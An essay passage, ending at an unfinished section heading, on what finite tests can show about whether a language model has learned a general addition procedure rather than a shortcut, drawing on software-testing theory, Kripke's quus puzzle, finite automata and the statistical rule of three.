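# How many and which test instances justify inferring that a model learned a general procedure

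## What would it mean for a model to have learned a general procedure?

A language model is a computer program that learns from very large amounts of text to predict which words come next, and in doing so becomes able to answer questions. Nobody programs the steps for adding two numbers into it. If it adds correctly, it has learned some way of adding during training, and its developers can't look up that method in its code. They mostly investigate it by asking the model questions whose answers they already know.

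An *instance* is a single concrete input, such as 3,405,321,647 + 2,362,148,355. The *domain* is the whole set of inputs that a claim covers, such as every pair of ten-digit numbers. There are 9 billion ten-digit numbers, which make about 8.1 × 10¹⁹ pairs, and checking them all at a million sums a second would take about two and a half million years. Any real test therefore uses only a few instances from the domain, and it matters how the tester picks them. A *distribution* gives each input its probability of occurring. Sums of random digits have a different distribution from the sums in a bank's accounts.

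A *benchmark* is a standardised set of instances that developers use to compare models, usually by the share each model answers correctly. *Line Goes Up?* (2025) argues against the common reading of rising benchmark scores as rising general ability, because the limits of benchmarks make the scores a poor measure of competence that carries over to other tasks.

Suppose a model correctly answers all of a thousand ten-digit addition problems. It may have learned a *general procedure*, a way of computing answers that is right on every input in the domain, apart from random errors. Or it may have learned a *shortcut*, which is right on common or easy inputs but wrong on others in the same domain.

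### Four models that add

Addition is a convenient case to study because the right answer is never in dispute and the wrong methods are easy to write down. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) reports that multi-digit addition has become an important test of whether language models learn procedures or memorise patterns, and that even a two-layer network can learn to add column by column with carries. So a model that adds well might be using the method children learn at school, or it might be doing something else. Four imaginary models illustrate the range.

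The *school algorithm* lines up the two numbers, starts at the right-hand column and works left. In each column it adds the two digits and any carry, writes down the last digit of the total, and carries 1 to the next column if the total is 10 or more.

*Carry-free addition* does the same but ignores the carries, so each column gives only the last digit of its own sum (addition modulo 10). *Carryless Arithmetic Mod 10* (2010) works out this arithmetic, in which 9 + 4 = 3 and 5 + 5 = 0. A carry-free model gives the right answer whenever no column adds up to 10 or more.

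The *short-carry* model handles nearly all carries correctly. A column whose two digits sum to 9 produces no carry of its own, but if a carry comes in from the right, the total becomes 10 and the carry passes to the left. The model errs only when a carry must pass through three or more such columns in a row. In that case it writes the 0 in each of the first three and then loses the carry.

The last is a *table of memorised sums*, which holds, say, a billion pairs of numbers with their correct totals. If a pair is in the table, it returns the stored total. Otherwise, it returns the total of the nearest pair it has. The billion entries cover about one pair in 81 billion.

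The sum given above as an example of an instance separates all four:

| Column | 10⁹ | 10⁸ | 10⁷ | 10⁶ | 10⁵ | 10⁴ | 10³ | 10² | 10 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First number | 3 | 4 | 0 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 4 | 7 |
| Second number | 2 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 8 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Sum of the two digits | 5 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 6 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 12 |
| School algorithm | 5 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
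| Short-carry | 5 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Carry-free | 5 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 6 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| Memorised table | 5 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 3 |

In the units column 7 + 5 makes 12, so the school algorithm writes 2 and carries 1. The tens, hundreds and thousands columns each sum to 9, and the carry turns each into 10, leaving three zeros. It then turns the 6 in the ten-thousands column into 7, and the total is 5,767,470,002. The short-carry model loses the carry just before the ten-thousands column and gives 5,767,460,002. The carry-free model never carries and gives 5,767,469,992. Suppose the nearest pair in the table is 3,405,401,112 and 2,362,037,871, so the table gives their total, 5,767,438,983. The size of an error on one instance is a poor guide to the method behind it. Here the carry-free answer is the closest of the wrong ones, only 10 away from the truth,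 although carry-free addition is far worse over the whole domain than the short-carry model.

Most sums would not have distinguished these models so clearly. When no column adds up to 10 or more, the carry-free, short-carry and school models all give the same answer. On sums with ordinary carries, the short-carry model still gives the same answer as the school algorithm.

Some real language models resemble the short-carry model. Language models write an answer from left to right, while carries travel from right to left, so a model that writes only the answer has to anticipate carries from columns it has not reached. *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) found evidence that small open models look just one column ahead. That is enough to get the first digit of 147 + 293, because 4 + 9 produces a carry whatever the units are. In 147 + 255, the middle digits sum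 to 9, so the first digit depends on whether the units column produces a carry, and a model that looks only one column ahead has to guess whether the answer begins with 3 or 4. The paper tested three-digit sums grouped by their pattern of carries, with 100 sums in each group. Two of the models, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, had trouble with the first digit only in the two groups where the middle column sums to 9.

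On unsorted sums, the same two models got the first digit right between 94.6 and 98.0 per cent of the time. Baeumel and colleagues calculate that one-column lookahead should score 97.4 per cent, but they treat all nineteen column sums, from 0 to 18, as equally likely. Two random digits sum to 9 one time in ten, so the figure should be nearer 95. The results therefore fit one-column lookahead less closely than they suggest, and the sorted groups are better evidence.

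### Right on average, or right everywhere

For an input x, f(x) is the model's answer and g(x) is the correct one. The model's *failure rate* under a distribution D is the probability that f(x) differs from g(x) when x is drawn from D. High average accuracy means that the failure rate is small under a particular D, whereas correctness on the whole domain means that f(x) = g(x) for every x in the domain, regardless of D.

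*Beyond Statistical Learning* (György, Lattimore and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of learning by their aims. In statistical learning, the approach behind present language models, the aim is a low average error on data like the training data. In exact learning, an idea the paper takes from the computer scientist Dana Angluin, the aim is the right answer on every input. If a model fails on even one input, its failure rate is 100 per cent under a distribution that puts all its weight on that input. Being right on every input is therefore the same as being right on average under every possible distribution, whereas a benchmark tests only one distribution or a handful.

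The short-carry model shows how much the averages can differ. It fails so rarely on random digits that a fairly long test could miss the failures, but it gets every problem wrong when the distribution contains only long carries. György and colleagues cite experiments in which trained networks behaved much like this, scoring perfectly on new examples from the training distribution but only at chance on another distribution over the same kind of problem.

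### Right answers and right workings

So far, "learned a general procedure" has been a claim about the function the model computes, that is, which answer it gives for each input. Many people also mean that the computation inside the model follows a correct algorithm, which is a claim about mechanism.

The algorithm need not be the one taught in schools. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for the assumption that a model lacks real competence whenever its method differs from the human one. They argue that a model with some other general algorithm for addition would be competent at addition, but a giant lookup table of memorised sums would not be, because it could not handle new cases.

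A table could, in principle, already contain every case it would be tested on. The philosopher Ned Block imagines such a machine in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) to argue against the view that intelligence is simply the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. Only finitely many conversations can be typed in an hour, and Block imagines programmers recording all those in which one party's replies make sense. When an interrogator types a sentence, the machine searches for a recorded conversation that begins with it and types out the next line. When the interrogator answers, it searches for one that begins with all three lines, and so on. The machine would reply sensibly to anything, yet Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every clever remark in advance. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends in part on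 the process that produces it.

Philosophers have disputed that conclusion. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence. Addition is a simpler case because it doesn't require deciding what intelligence is. A table of memorised sums that contained all 8.1 × 10¹⁹ pairs would give the right answer on every input in the domain. The claim about the function would be true of this table, but the claim about mechanism would be false because the table never adds anything.

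Block considered the objection that his lookup-table machine would need more recorded conversations than there are particles in the universe, and replied that his argument required only that the machine be logically possible. That reply works for a claim about the concept of intelligence, but it doesn't help someone who suspects that an actual model is a lookup table, because an actual model has limited storage. The complete table of ten-digit sums would take up roughly 350 million terabytes, while a model with seven billion parameters fits in about fourteen gigabytes. If a model of that size were right on every pair, it would have to be computing the answers somehow. The claim about the function would therefore rule out pure memory, but it would leave open which computation the model performs.

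It is hard to tell from a model's internal activity whether it has learned a general procedure. Researchers have found circuits that contribute to addition in some models, but finding the right quantities inside a model does not show that the model uses them. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) could read the carries from the internal activity of a seven-billion-parameter model, yet altering that activity did not reliably change the answer as a changed carry should.

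### Slips

The readings also differ when a model has a sound mechanism but gives some wrong answers, as people who know how to add sometimes do with a long column of figures. Linguists' standard terms for this distinction come from Noam Chomsky's *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), where *competence* is a speaker's knowledge of the language and *performance* is the actual use of it, including false starts, lapses of memory and random errors. Millière and Rathkopf restate the distinction so that it fits machines without assuming that they know anything: performance is how closely a system's behaviour meets the standard for a task, and competence is its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who cheats performs well without competence, while a nervous student may be competent but perform badly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes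 that passing one test does not establish that a model has a capacity, and failing one does not disprove it.

Every failure could easily be excused as a slip, so it helps to know what a slip looks like. VanLehn, in *Acquiring Procedural Skills From Lesson Sequences*, describes earlier studies which found that pupils doing multicolumn subtraction had a surprising variety of "bugs", small misconceptions that cause systematic errors. A bug recurs whenever the same kind of problem does, while a slip is an occasional error on a problem that the same pupil gets right at other times. Carry-free addition and the short-carry model's lost carry are both bugs in this sense.

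Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, asked leading models of 2025 to add two numbers of up to 100 digits and give only the answer. A large share of the mistakes were what they call close carries, where the model carries from a column that sums to 9 or fails to carry from one that sums to 10. They then compared the errors with a simple hypothesis that the model goes wrong with the same probability p at each close column (one that sums to 9 or 10), independently of the others. Under this hypothesis, the model gets a sum with n close columns right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. About a fifth of columns are close, so if p were 1 per cent, a model would get about 98 per cent of typical ten-digit sums right but only about 82 per cent of hundred-digit ones, with no change in its method.

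The hypothesis was tested on problems with exactly 15 close columns, by counting how many of those columns the model got past before its first mistake. The counts often followed the predicted curve well, most closely for Gemma 3 27B, though several models made fewer mistakes at the last close column than predicted.

A correct procedure with random slips would produce errors of this kind, but the errors do not prove that the model has such a procedure. A model that only estimated each column's total would also be most uncertain between 9 and 10. Bie and colleagues conclude that the models have not learned a reliable way to add.

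### What turns on the answer

A company that uses a model to add up its accounts will give it sums that nobody tested. If the company needed only the tested sums, it could use a list of answers instead of a model. György and colleagues point out that the developer of a general-purpose system does not have the distribution of its future inputs, so the company's supplier cannot simply test the model on that distribution.

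The digits in accounts are not random, so a model that passes a test on random sums may still fail on real ones. Suppose the short-carry model has passed such a test, and someone asks it to add 20,000,000.01 and 14,999,999.99. In hundredths these are ten-digit numbers, and seven columns in a row sum to 9. The model returns 34,999,900.00, which is 100 too little. Repeating the calculation would help catch an occasional slip, but it won't catch this error because the model makes it every time.

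The company needs the claim about the function to hold throughout the domain, with a tolerable rate of slips. A correct mechanism is useful to it only as a reason to believe that the untested answers are right, or if the domain later grows. The complete table of ten-digit sums would work as well as the school algorithm until the company had to add an eleven-digit balance.

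## Why can no finite set of tests settle the question without assumptions?

Suppose the company's supplier tests its model on a thousand ten-digit sums and finds every answer right. A program that adds correctly except on one untested pair, where it returns the true total plus 1, would have passed the same test. The error could be of any other size and at any other untested pair. Any finite set of answers fits infinitely many functions, which philosophers call *underdetermination*. Testing more pairs leaves fewer places for an exception, but only testing every pair would rule out all exceptions, and that is impossible if the domain is all whole numbers.

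### Quus

The best-known example comes from the philosopher Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Kripke imagines someone who has never added numbers as large as 57 and now works out that 68 + 57 is 125. A sceptic suggests that this person has always used "plus" for a different function, *quus*, which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. In Sider's account of the puzzle, *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, the person has worked through only finitely many examples, all of which fit quus as well as they fit plus. The sceptic therefore claims that someone who wants to go on using the word as before should answer 5.

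Kripke's question is about meaning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), the sceptic grants the person a perfect memory and full knowledge of their own mind and behaviour, and asks which of those facts makes it true that they meant plus. Past sums don't help. A rule learned at school doesn't either, because the sceptic can give its words a deviant reading too. The sceptic also rejects the reply that the person meant plus because they were disposed to give the sum whenever anyone asked. People are disposed to add only numbers small enough for them to handle, and the sceptic can redefine quus so that it differs from plus beyond that size. The sceptic concludes that no fact makes it true that the person meant plus, and philosophers still disagree about how to respond.

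A tester has an easier problem, because the claim is about which answers a model gives, not what it means by "+". Asking the model for 68 + 57 would expose quus with a threshold of 57, but not quus with a threshold just above the largest number in the test. The point about dispositions also applies to models. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so some numbers are too long for it to add, and anyone who claims that it can add has to specify which numbers they mean.

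Ordinary software has faults of this kind. In *Behaviourally Adequate Software Testing*, Fraser and Walkinshaw give a twelve-line program that computes a person's body mass index and prints a category. One line has 21 where it should have 25, so the program labels people with an index between 21 and 25 as overweight instead of normal. The paper's five test cases together exercise every path through the code, and the program categorises all five correctly. Their indexes are about 17.5, 20.8, 26.2, 31.1 and 43.0, so none falls in the range where the program is wrong. A test with someone 1.80 metres tall who weighs 75 kilograms, and so has an index of 23.1, would have exposed the fault.

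### Reliable and valid criteria

In 1972 the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra remarked that testing can show that a program has bugs but never that it has none. Goodenough and Gerhart, in *Toward a theory of test data selection* (1975), worked out what a test would need to show that a program has no bugs. They studied *test criteria*, which are rules for deciding which sets of inputs count as a sufficient test. For example, "any thousand ten-digit sums" is a criterion that many different sets satisfy.

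*A Contribution to the Theory of Program Testing* (Bougé, 1985) puts their two definitions in logical form. A program passes a set of inputs if it is right on every input in the set. A criterion is *reliable* for a program if the program passes either every set that satisfies the criterion or none of them. The criterion is *valid* for the program if, whenever the program errs anywhere in its domain, the program fails at least one set that satisfies the criterion.

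If a criterion were both valid and reliable, passing even one test set that satisfies it would prove that a program has no errors. A program with an error would fail at least one such set because the criterion is valid, and therefore all of them because it is reliable.

The short-carry model, which loses a carry that has to pass through three or more columns summing to 9, shows that a criterion can have either property without the other. The criterion "any thousand sums without carries" is reliable but not valid for this model, because the model passes every such set. "Any thousand sums" is valid but not reliable, because many but not all of those sets contain a long carry. "Any thousand sums that include a carry through at least three columns" is both, so a tester who used it would be certain to detect the fault. But only someone who already suspected this fault would choose that criterion,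 and it isn't reliable for a model that loses carries after five columns.

*Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, by Zhu, Hall and May, cites a later proof that every criterion is reliable, valid or both for any given program. If a criterion isn't reliable, the program fails some test set that satisfies it, which is enough to make the criterion valid. It is harder to find a criterion with both properties and to know that it has them. Bougé divides the work into a part that anyone can calculate, which is running the tests, and a "transcendental" part, which is proving that the criterion is good enough.

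Howden (1976) proved in *Reliability of the Path Analysis Testing Strategy* that no algorithm can supply, for every program, a finite test set that the program passes only if it is correct. This follows from the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops running, which Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can answer in every case. For any program M, we can build a second program that takes a number n, runs M for n steps, and returns 1 if M has stopped by then and 0 if it hasn't. The second program always returns 0 exactly when M never stops. If an algorithm could supply the test sets, we could use it to get a test set for the claim "this program always returns 0", run those tests, and learn whether M ever stops. This would work for every M, which Turing proved impossible.

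Every program has a suitable finite test set. If the program is faulty, one input on which it fails is enough, and if it is correct, no inputs are needed. The theorem rules out only a general way of finding that set without already knowing which case applies. For ten-digit addition, the obstacle is time, since a computer could in principle try every pair but would need two and a half million years.

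### Adequacy against rivals

Zhu and colleagues report that after these results, researchers stopped looking for ideal criteria and sought usable approximations. One approach is to specify in advance which other programs the program under test might be. In *Testing by Means of Inductive Program Learning*, Bergadano and Gunetti restate two notions of correctness that Budd and Angluin distinguished in 1982. Under the first, a correct program is known, and a test set is good if agreement with that program on the test set implies agreement everywhere. Under the second, no correct program is known, but a known set of alternatives contains at least one. A test set is then *adequate* if it distinguishes the program under test from every alternative that computes a different function.

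If one of the alternatives is correct, passing an adequate test set proves that the program is correct. A program that passes gives the same answers as the correct alternative on every test. If the two differed on any input, an adequate set would include a test on which they differ, so they must compute the same function.

The number of test instances needed depends on which procedures are candidates. If the only candidates are the school algorithm, carry-free addition, the short-carry model and the table of memorised sums, the single sum 3,405,321,647 + 2,362,148,355 is an adequate test set, because all but the school algorithm get it wrong. If a fifth candidate loses carries only after four columns, that sum no longer suffices, because its carry passes through only three.

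*Finiteness and Bounds of Complete Test Point Sets for Program Verification* (1976) proves that finitely many test instances are always enough to rule out a finite set of rival procedures, and that the expected number needed is at most the logarithm of the number of rivals. For example, if each instance eliminated half of the remaining rivals, twenty instances would rule out a million. This bound applies only to the average. In the worst case, where each of a million rivals errs on a different single input, ruling them all out takes a million instances.

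Bergadano and Gunetti built a system that finds adequate test sets by comparing a program with alternative programs. It starts with no tests and searches for an alternative that matches the program on every test so far. When it finds one, it looks for an input on which the two disagree, adds that input to the test set, and searches again. It stops when no such alternative is left. The tester has to supply the alternatives, because Bergadano and Gunetti doubt that a general-purpose set of them would be useful, since each problem has its own likely mistakes.

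Under a related standard that Elaine Weyuker proposed in 1983, a test set is adequate if someone could infer the program from the test inputs and outputs alone, and the inferred program also matches the specification. The five body-mass cases fail this standard badly because, as Fraser and Walkinshaw remark, they reveal almost nothing about how height and weight determine the category. The standard is hard to apply because exact inference usually takes an infeasible number of tests, and no general method can check that the inferred program equals the original. In their own system, Fraser and Walkinshaw settle for an inferred model that is approximately right with high probability.

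Weyuker's standard also depends on assumptions about rivals, which are built into the method of inference. Given a thousand sums without carries, one learner might infer ordinary addition and another carry-free addition, and both fit the data equally well. Bergadano and Gunetti point out that nearly every approach to learning from examples has to fix the class of possible programs beforehand, and that a neural network's structure does this. A tester who infers a model's procedure from its answers therefore faces the same kind of problem as the model did in training.

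### Mutation testing

Mutation testing automatically generates rival programs by making small changes to the program under test, such as replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to" or deleting a statement. Each altered program is a *mutant*, and a test set kills a mutant if its output differs from the original's on at least one test input. The *mutation score* is the percentage of mutants killed, excluding those that compute the same function as the original.

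*Fault-Based Testing* (2007), a textbook chapter, applies the method to a program that converts line endings between operating systems. Seven test files killed one of four mutants, and one of the three survivors was equivalent to the original. An eighth file, which mixed DOS and Unix line endings, killed another. It also exposed a fault in the original program, which one of the chapter's authors had been using regularly and believed to be correct.

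Inferring "the program is correct" from "every mutant is dead" requires two assumptions. The *competent-programmer hypothesis* is that the programmer wrote something that differs from a correct program by only a small change in the text. The *coupling effect* is that tests which catch all the simple faults also catch the complicated ones. Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980) acknowledge in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation* that a program that passes is either correct or "pathological", meaning that no competent programmer would have written it.

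Budd and colleagues proved the coupling effect for some restricted kinds of program, including decision tables. Each rule in a decision table lists a yes, a no or a "don't care" for each of several conditions, and then the actions to take. A table with n conditions and m rules has nm entries and at most two mutants per entry, so killing them all takes at most 2nm tests. With 20 conditions and 10 rules, that is 400 tests, compared with about a million possible inputs. They prove that such a test set also rules out every other table with the same conditions and actions, provided that, among other things, no two rules prescribe the same actions.

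In their example of what happens without that proviso, two tables use the same four yes-or-no conditions. The first table acts when the first and third answers match, and the second acts when the second and fourth match. Eight of the sixteen possible inputs are enough to kill every mutant of the first table, and they are exactly the inputs on which both pairs match or neither does. The second table therefore gives the right result on all eight, although it checks none of the right conditions, and it gives the wrong result on the input no, no, yes, no.

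At the other extreme, Budd and colleagues describe a class of programs for which one test is enough. These are LISP programs that only take lists apart and rejoin the pieces, without unnecessary steps. If every item in the input list is different, the output shows where each piece came from, and two such programs that give the same output for one input of this kind do so for all of them.

### Assumptions about classes and sizes

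A tester can also make assumptions about the program directly, without listing rivals. Bernot, in *A Theory of Test Selection from Formal Specifications*, drawing on joint work with Marie-Claude Gaudel and Bruno Marre, argues that the tester should state the assumptions first and then choose instances to suit them. The tester looks for a set of assumptions H and a test set T such that, if H holds, the program passes T exactly when it is correct. Stronger assumptions allow a smaller test set. T can be empty if H is "the program is correct", but it has to contain every input if H is very weak.

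Between those extremes, Bernot defines two kinds of assumption that testers commonly make without saying so. The *uniformity hypothesis* is that, once the domain is divided into classes, a program that is right on one member of a class is right on all of them. The *regularity hypothesis* of level k is that a program that is right on every input up to size k is right on every larger one. Bernot's example is a program that inserts a number into a sorted list. A regularity hypothesis of level 3 reduces infinitely many lists to seven small expressions, and three of these are enough to represent the basic list shapes. The tester then has to fill in up to four numbers, which can stand in 24 different orders. Under a uniformity hypothesis, one choice of numbers for each order is enough. Bernot concedes that both hypotheses may look unreasonable, but defends them as an honest account of what testers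 do anyway.

For addition, the natural classes are patterns of carries. The two digits in a column can total 8 or less, exactly 9, or 10 or more, and which of these holds in each column determines where carries start and stop. Ten columns give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 patterns. A tester who assumes uniformity within each pattern can replace 8.1 × 10¹⁹ pairs with 59,049 sums, and these would catch the short-carry model. Baeumel and colleagues relied on a weaker form of the same idea when they tested a hundred sums from each carry pattern. But the assumption can be false. If the tester always uses 5 + 5 to make a column carry, a model that computes 7 + 8 as 16 could still get all 59,049 sums right.

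Regularity can fail as well. The short-carry model correctly adds all million pairs of numbers up to 999, because three-digit numbers are too short for a carry to pass through three columns. At four digits, it gets 4,995 + 5,005 wrong, returning 0000 instead of 10,000. A regularity hypothesis of level 3 is therefore false for this model. Level 4 would have been enough to catch the error, but the tester cannot tell from the million correct answers which level to choose.

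Daniel Jackson, who designed the modelling language Alloy, uses a looser assumption called the *small-scope hypothesis*. It holds that most faults occur on some small input, so testing every small input will find most faults. Unlike regularity, this is a generalisation about faults across programs, and it does not guarantee anything about a particular program.

### Two cases where finitely many instances suffice

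A polynomial of degree at most d is a function such as 3x² − x + 4 in which no power of x is higher than d. Any d + 1 points determine it. If two such polynomials agree at d + 1 points, their difference has degree at most d and equals zero at those points. A polynomial of that degree can't have so many zeros unless it is zero everywhere, so the two are the same.

Whether a finite set of points identifies a polynomial depends on the limit on its degree. Suppose the right function is x², and a tester checks the model's answers at 0, 1, 2 and 3. If the model's function is a polynomial of degree at most 3, four correct answers show that it is x². Without that limit, it could also be x² + x(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3), which matches x² at all four points but gives 40 instead of 16 at 4. Similarly, if we assume that the model's answer to x + y has the form ax + by + c for fixed a, b and c, then 0 + 0,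 1 + 0 and 0 + 1 are enough to test addition. Without that assumption, they don't rule out carry-free addition or quus, which both give the right answers to those three sums.

The other case is the *finite automaton*, a machine with a fixed number of states that reads a string one letter at a time, moves between states by fixed rules, and then accepts or rejects the string. If two automata with m and n states accept different sets of strings, they disagree on some string of at most m + n − 2 letters.

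To see why, we can sort all m + n states into groups, with two states in the same group if no string of up to k letters tells them apart. With k = 0 there are two groups, the accepting and the rejecting states. (If there were only one group, the machines would never differ.) Each time k goes up by 1, either at least one group splits or no group will ever split again. There can't be more groups than states, so splitting ends after at most m + n − 2 steps. If the two starting states are still in the same group at that point, they behave alike on every string.

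A machine that reads the letters a and b and accepts strings with an odd number of a's needs two states, "even so far" and "odd so far". To rule out rivals with up to 5 states, a tester has to try strings of up to 2 + 5 − 2 = 5 letters, of which there are 63, including the empty string. For rivals with up to 20 states, the limit is 20 letters and there are 2,097,151 strings. Strings of the maximum length can be necessary. For example, a five-state rival can count a's correctly up to four and go wrong on the fifth, so the shortest string that exposes it is aaaaa. This rival is a machine version of quus.

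In *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines* (1978), Chow accepted that the general problem has no solution and considered only the parts of a program that such machines can model. Chow's *W-method* avoids trying every string. For each state of the correct machine, the tester picks a string that leads there and extends it by each letter in turn, so that the tests cover every move the machine can make. After each move, the tester adds strings that tell the states apart, to check that the move ended in the right state. If rivals may have e more states than the correct machine, the tester also inserts every string of up to e letters before that last check.

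One of the odd-a machine's two states accepts and the other rejects, which is enough to tell them apart. Against two-state rivals, the method therefore needs only the empty string, a, b, aa and ab. The first two answers show that the rival has one rejecting and one accepting state, and the other three fix its remaining moves.

| Rivals with up to | Longest string | All strings | W-method |
|---|---|---|---|
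| 2 states | 2 | 7 | 5 |
| 5 states | 5 | 63 | 47 |
| 10 states | 10 | 2,047 | 1,535 |
| 20 states | 20 | 2,097,151 | 1,572,863 |

When the correct machine is tiny and the rivals are large, the W-method saves only about a quarter of the tests. It saves far more when the correct machine is large and the rivals are no larger. If both have up to 20 states, exhaustive testing would mean trying all of the roughly 550 billion strings of up to 38 letters, whereas the W-method needs at most 779 strings. With a two-letter alphabet, each extra state allowed to the rivals roughly doubles that number. Most of the tests are needed because we don't know how much bigger than necessary the machine might be.

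### Trained networks

No programmer writes a trained network line by line, so we can't assume, as mutation testing does, that a competent programmer has kept it close to a correct program. Training pushes the network towards right answers on inputs like the training examples, but this doesn't guarantee that its procedure is a small edit away from a correct one. The two decision tables are a fair model of what can go wrong. If the two pairs of conditions either both match or both differ in every training example, a network that has learned to look at the second pair gets every training example right. No small edit turns its procedure into the correct one, so tests designed to catch small edits may well miss it.

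The coupling effect is no safer an assumption. Budd and colleagues proved it only for narrow classes of program, and it failed even for decision tables when they dropped one condition. *Fault-Based Testing* sensibly argues that the method can be useful without full belief in its assumptions, but that any conclusion is only as good as the list of faults behind it, which should come from data on real faults. Some of that data exists for language models. Baeumel and colleagues found one-column lookahead in small models, and Bie and colleagues found close carries in larger ones. Both are good candidates for a list of rivals for addition, but they come from particular models, and a new model may have faults that nobody has catalogued.

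Uniformity is doubtful because the classes that seem natural to a tester, such as carry patterns, may not be the ones that matter inside the model. A network might do better on round numbers, or on sums that are common in its training text, even among sums with the same carry pattern.

The automaton bound applies to any machine with finitely many states, but for a network it is too large to use in practice. A working memory of just a thousand bits allows 2¹⁰⁰⁰ states, so the bound would require testing strings of about that length. This is one reason to look for length bounds that use the specific design of transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models.

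A network of fixed design and size has only finitely many rivals, but ruling them all out could still require testing every possible pair. Fourteen gigabytes of parameters are 112 billion bits, so there are at most 2 to the power of 112 billion different settings. The base-2 logarithm of that, 112 billion, is a large but conceivable number of tests, but it bounds only an average, and addition probably needs more tests than the average. A network that can add correctly can probably also, with slightly different parameters, add correctly everywhere except on one chosen pair. If the rivals include such a network for every pair, an adequate test set has to contain all 8.1 × 10¹⁹ pairs.

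So a limit on the size of the network isn't enough, and the tester also has to dismiss some rivals as too unlikely. That seems reasonable for a single arbitrary exception, since ordinary training is unlikely to single out that pair. Kripke likewise called the quus hypothesis "absolutely wild" while insisting that logic alone doesn't exclude it. The short-carry model is more plausible, because long carries are an obvious difficulty for a model that writes its answer from left to right. A tester who doesn't trust any such judgement about rivals can draw instances at random instead, but then the conclusion covers only how often the model fails under the distribution that the instances came from.

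## How many randomly drawn instances are needed, and what do they show?

A model with failure rate p answers a randomly drawn input correctly with probability 1 − p. If a tester draws n inputs independently from the same distribution, the model answers all of them correctly with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This holds whatever procedure the model has learned, so the tester doesn't need to list the alternatives. The formula does require a *fresh sample*, meaning instances that come from the distribution of interest and had no influence on training.

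### A test with no failures

Suppose the model passes all n tests. The higher its failure rate, the less likely that result was. To find the rate at which it would have had a probability of only 5 per cent, we set (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If a model passes all n randomly drawn tests, the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/n), because a model with a higher failure rate would have failed at least one test more than 95 per cent of the time. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large n this limit is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. From the supplier's thousand correct sums, the tester can infer with the same confidence that the failure rate is below 0.3 per cent, but only if the supplier drew the sums at random.

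| Failure rate to rule out | Tests without a failure, 95% confidence | Tests without a failure, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| One in a million | 2,995,731 | 4,605,168 |

Ruling out a failure rate ten times lower takes about ten times as many tests, while raising confidence from 95 to 99 per cent takes only about one and a half times as many. The size of the domain makes no difference, so we learn as much about the failure rate from a thousand random sums of ten-digit numbers as from a thousand random sums of three-digit numbers.

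*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) traces this result to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and applies it to AdvBench, a set of 520 prompts meant to elicit harmful answers. If a model answers none of them harmfully, its rate of harmful answers is below 0.57 per cent, but only for prompts of that kind.

The 95 per cent describes how often, over repeated tests, the method gives a limit above the true failure rate. It is not the probability that this particular model's failure rate is below the limit, because that also depends on what we believed before the test.

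### Finding the short-carry model at random

The short-carry model gives a wrong answer when one column sums to 10 or more and the next three columns to the left each sum to 9. Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, 45 sum to 10 or more and 10 sum to exactly 9. The probability that such a chain starts in a given column is therefore 0.45 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00045. It can start in any of the first seven columns from the right, which gives 7 × 0.00045 = 0.00315. Correcting for leading digits that can't be 0 and for sums with two chains reduces this to 0.00314, or about 0.3 per cent.

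The chance that 300 random sums all miss the fault is (1 − 0.00314)³⁰⁰, which is about 39 per cent. For a 95 per cent chance of at least one failure, the tester needs about 950 sums. The supplier's test of a thousand would still miss the fault about 4 per cent of the time.

Someone who suspects that the model loses long carries needs only one sum. In 9,999,999,999 + 1, the carry from the units column has to pass through nine columns, and the short-carry model returns 9,999,990,000 instead of 10,000,000,000. If both numbers must have ten digits, 8,999,999,999 + 1,000,000,001 works just as well. That sum also exposes models that carry further before they go wrong, which random testing finds much more slowly:

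| Columns a carry can pass through before the model loses it | Failure rate on random ten-digit sums | Random sums for a 95% chance of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| None (carry-free) | 99.8% | 1 |
| 3 (short-carry) | 0.31% | 952 |
| 4 | 0.027% | about 11,100 |
| 5 | 0.0022% | about 133,000 |
| 9 | one in 2.25 billion | about 6.7 billion |

If a model errs on just one pair, the error is even harder to find, because the tester would have to draw about three times as many random pairs as the domain contains.

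How much an error-free test should change our minds depends on the alternatives. Kaur compares two hypotheses by dividing the probability of the test result under one by its probability under the other. The school algorithm, if carried out without slips, is certain to pass a test of a thousand sums, whereas the short-carry model passes with probability 0.043. Someone who first thought the short-carry model ten times as likely as the school algorithm should, after a pass, think it 0.43 times as likely. If those are the only two candidates, there is still a 30 per cent chance that the model has the short-carry fault.

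### Estimating accuracy

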